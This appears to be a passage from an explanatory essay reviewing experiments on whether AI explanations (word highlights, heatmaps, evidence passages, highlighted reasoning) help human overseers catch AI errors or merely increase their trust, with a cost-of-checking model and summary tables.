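Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Every group with AI help saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some groups also saw words highlighted by LIME. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without highlights and 88% of the time with highlights that supported the prediction. The averages were close because the highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with questions from a law school admission test, for which the explanations were written arguments.

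The exception was book reviews, where people who saw the highlights were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people would not have made the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail on easy cases and stop following it. An overseer rarely gets feedback this quickly.

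When one of the researchers selected the highlighted phrases by hand, accuracy did not improve significantly, but people liked the help more. On beer reviews, 70% called the help useful when it included hand-picked highlights that also showed evidence for the other answer when the model's confidence was low, compared with 57% when it showed only the model's confidence.

Even a meaningless display may raise trust. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which randomly generated heatmaps increased people's trust in an AI's advice on detecting deceptive reviews. People are close to chance at this task, so they had little basis for noticing that the heatmaps were meaningless. Peters and colleagues also point out that the experiment doesn't show whether people overlooked wrong advice or noticed it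 was wrong and followed it anyway. A better heatmap might help people notice wrong advice, but it would do little to stop them from following advice they already know is wrong.

### How a display persuades

One proposed mechanism is that people take any explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. The results with random heatmaps fit this account well. Bansal and colleagues noticed a related habit in some participants, who followed the AI whenever they were unsure. They compare this to a psychological theory that people assume a speaker is truthful until something, such as low stated confidence, makes them suspicious. A tidy display may give such people less reason to become suspicious.

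Confirmation is a different mechanism because it depends on what the display shows. Highlights that support only the predicted answer leave out the evidence against it. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If the AI calls it positive and colours the opening sentence, a reader already inclined to agree can stop reading there. Bansal and colleagues coloured the evidence for both answers. This reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice in a pilot study, but did not significantly improve accuracy in the main study.

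People also accept wrong answers that match what they already believe, even without any display. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with 78.2% of a language model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

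Readers may also fail to separate what a highlight shows about the text from what it shows about the AI. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, tended to treat an explanation as information about both. One said that "it shows whether the review is good". A reader who does this takes a sensible-looking phrase as evidence about the review and also as evidence that the AI judged it well. The vast majority of the participants disliked word highlighting, and one asked for a short note on why the highlighted words mattered. Disliking a display doesn't guarantee caution, since people can still follow its advice.

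### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is not an inevitable response to explanations. In most earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no reason to check.

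A simple formula captures the idea, though the paper does not write it this way. Suppose a person thinks the AI is wrong with probability $q$, would lose $B$ by accepting a wrong answer, and needs effort worth $c$ to find out. Checking is worthwhile if

$$q\,B > c$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $B$ = 50 cents, checking is worth up to $qB$ = 10 cents of effort. If solving the task from scratch feels like 15 cents of effort, the person accepts the AI's answer. If an explanation cuts the effort to 3 cents, the person checks. But a display can also lower $q$ by making the AI look competent. If it halves $q$ to 0.1, checking is worth only 5 cents, so someone who would have spent 8 cents of effort on checking will stop unless the display also reduces that effort. Under this formula, a display can therefore either reduce or increase overreliance.

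Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on mazes with four possible exits, in five studies with 731 people in total. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions the screen highlighted the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no observable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall.

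Other variations were also consistent with the account. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people given them accepted wrong exits about as often as people shown only the suggestion. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero. However, only 15 people saw that version, and a system that could mark its own errors this way would have little need for an overseer to find them.

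A highlighted path through a maze is a much better explanation than a heatmap, because anyone can follow it and prove or disprove the answer from it alone. The maze equivalent of a heatmap would be a coloured patch near one of the exits, and the viewer would still have to solve the whole maze.

### A place to look and a way to check

Text that contains the answer is more like the highlighted path. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (2021), González, Bansal and colleagues had over 500 crowd workers accept or reject a system's answers to factual questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some workers received only the answer and the system's confidence, while others also received the Wikipedia sentence or paragraph that the answer came from.

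| What people received | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| With evidence sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| With evidence sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
| With evidence paragraph, on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as supporters of displays hope. The group given only confidence heard the answers, so the on-screen versions could have helped partly because people read them instead of listening. The spoken sentence avoids this problem and still helped. A spoken paragraph did not help significantly, presumably because it was harder to take in, which fits the account based on the effort of checking. The study also excluded questions where the answer was right but the passage didn't support it, and a real system would include such cases.

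González and colleagues attribute the difference from the review experiments to how much a single passage can establish. One sentence can confirm who played a part in a film, but one phrase of praise can't confirm that a review is positive, because the next phrase may contradict it. Their participants still made mistakes when a passage only hinted at the answer. Asked to judge whether Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents, many accepted the answer after reading that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. The passage made the answer plausible but didn't mention adoption.

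Applied to attention displays and saliency maps, this reasoning separates cases that look alike on the screen:

| What the display colours | What the overseer must still do | Does the coloured part settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that names a patient's current drug | Read it and check the date | Usually |
| A possible fracture on an X-ray | Examine that spot | Often, for a trained reader |
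| A tumour, when the question is its grade | Grade the tumour | No |
| An insult in a post that may be quoting it | Read the whole post | No |
| Nothing, on a scan the system calls healthy | Search the whole scan | No |

In the first two rows, checking takes much less work with the display. In the others, it takes nearly as much work as without the display, and the overseer may only have gained a reason to feel confident. The neurosurgeons' task of grading brain tumours belongs in the third row, which may be one reason heatmaps added so little to their accuracy. Even in the first two rows, the overseer checks the output, not how the system reached it.

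The account is incomplete because it assumes that people know roughly how reliable the system is and how much effort checking will take. An overseer who wrongly believes that the system never fails will not check, however easy checking becomes.

### Highlighted answers from language models

*HoT* (2025) tested a format in which a language model highlights facts in the question and refers back to them in its written reasoning. People had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. With highlights, they took nearly 25% less time on average and were better at recognising correct answers. But the highlights also tended to make people believe an answer was accurate.

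The paper's defence is that language models are right more often than they are wrong, so the highlights should improve accuracy across a whole dataset. That may well be true, and it is reasonable to accept some errors in exchange for quick answers to everyday questions. But it is a poor argument for using the highlights in oversight, where a person's job is to catch the remaining errors.

The search results in *Catch Me if You Search* had the opposite effect: people detected errors better and had a lower opinion of the model. The results gave them information from outside the model, whereas highlights in an answer rearrange what the model has already produced. If the model misreads a fact in the question, a highlighted link between that fact and the faulty step may make the step look better supported. However, the search results required much more reading, and the participants had no personal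 stake in finding the right answer.

### The average over many studies

For the most recent meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same team, covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

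Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence about heatmaps because the analysis left out simple classifiers and simulated AI systems, which excluded many of the experiments on saliency maps and highlighted words. It also compares separate experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and say that it does not establish a cause.

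Even a real causal effect could come from people following all advice more often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The gains in AutoAnalysis were much larger where the AI alone was stronger, and in those cases following its advice more often is enough to raise performance. AutoAnalysis pools measures of overall performance, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so an experiment in which people caught more errors can contribute the same number as one in which they only followed a good system more often.
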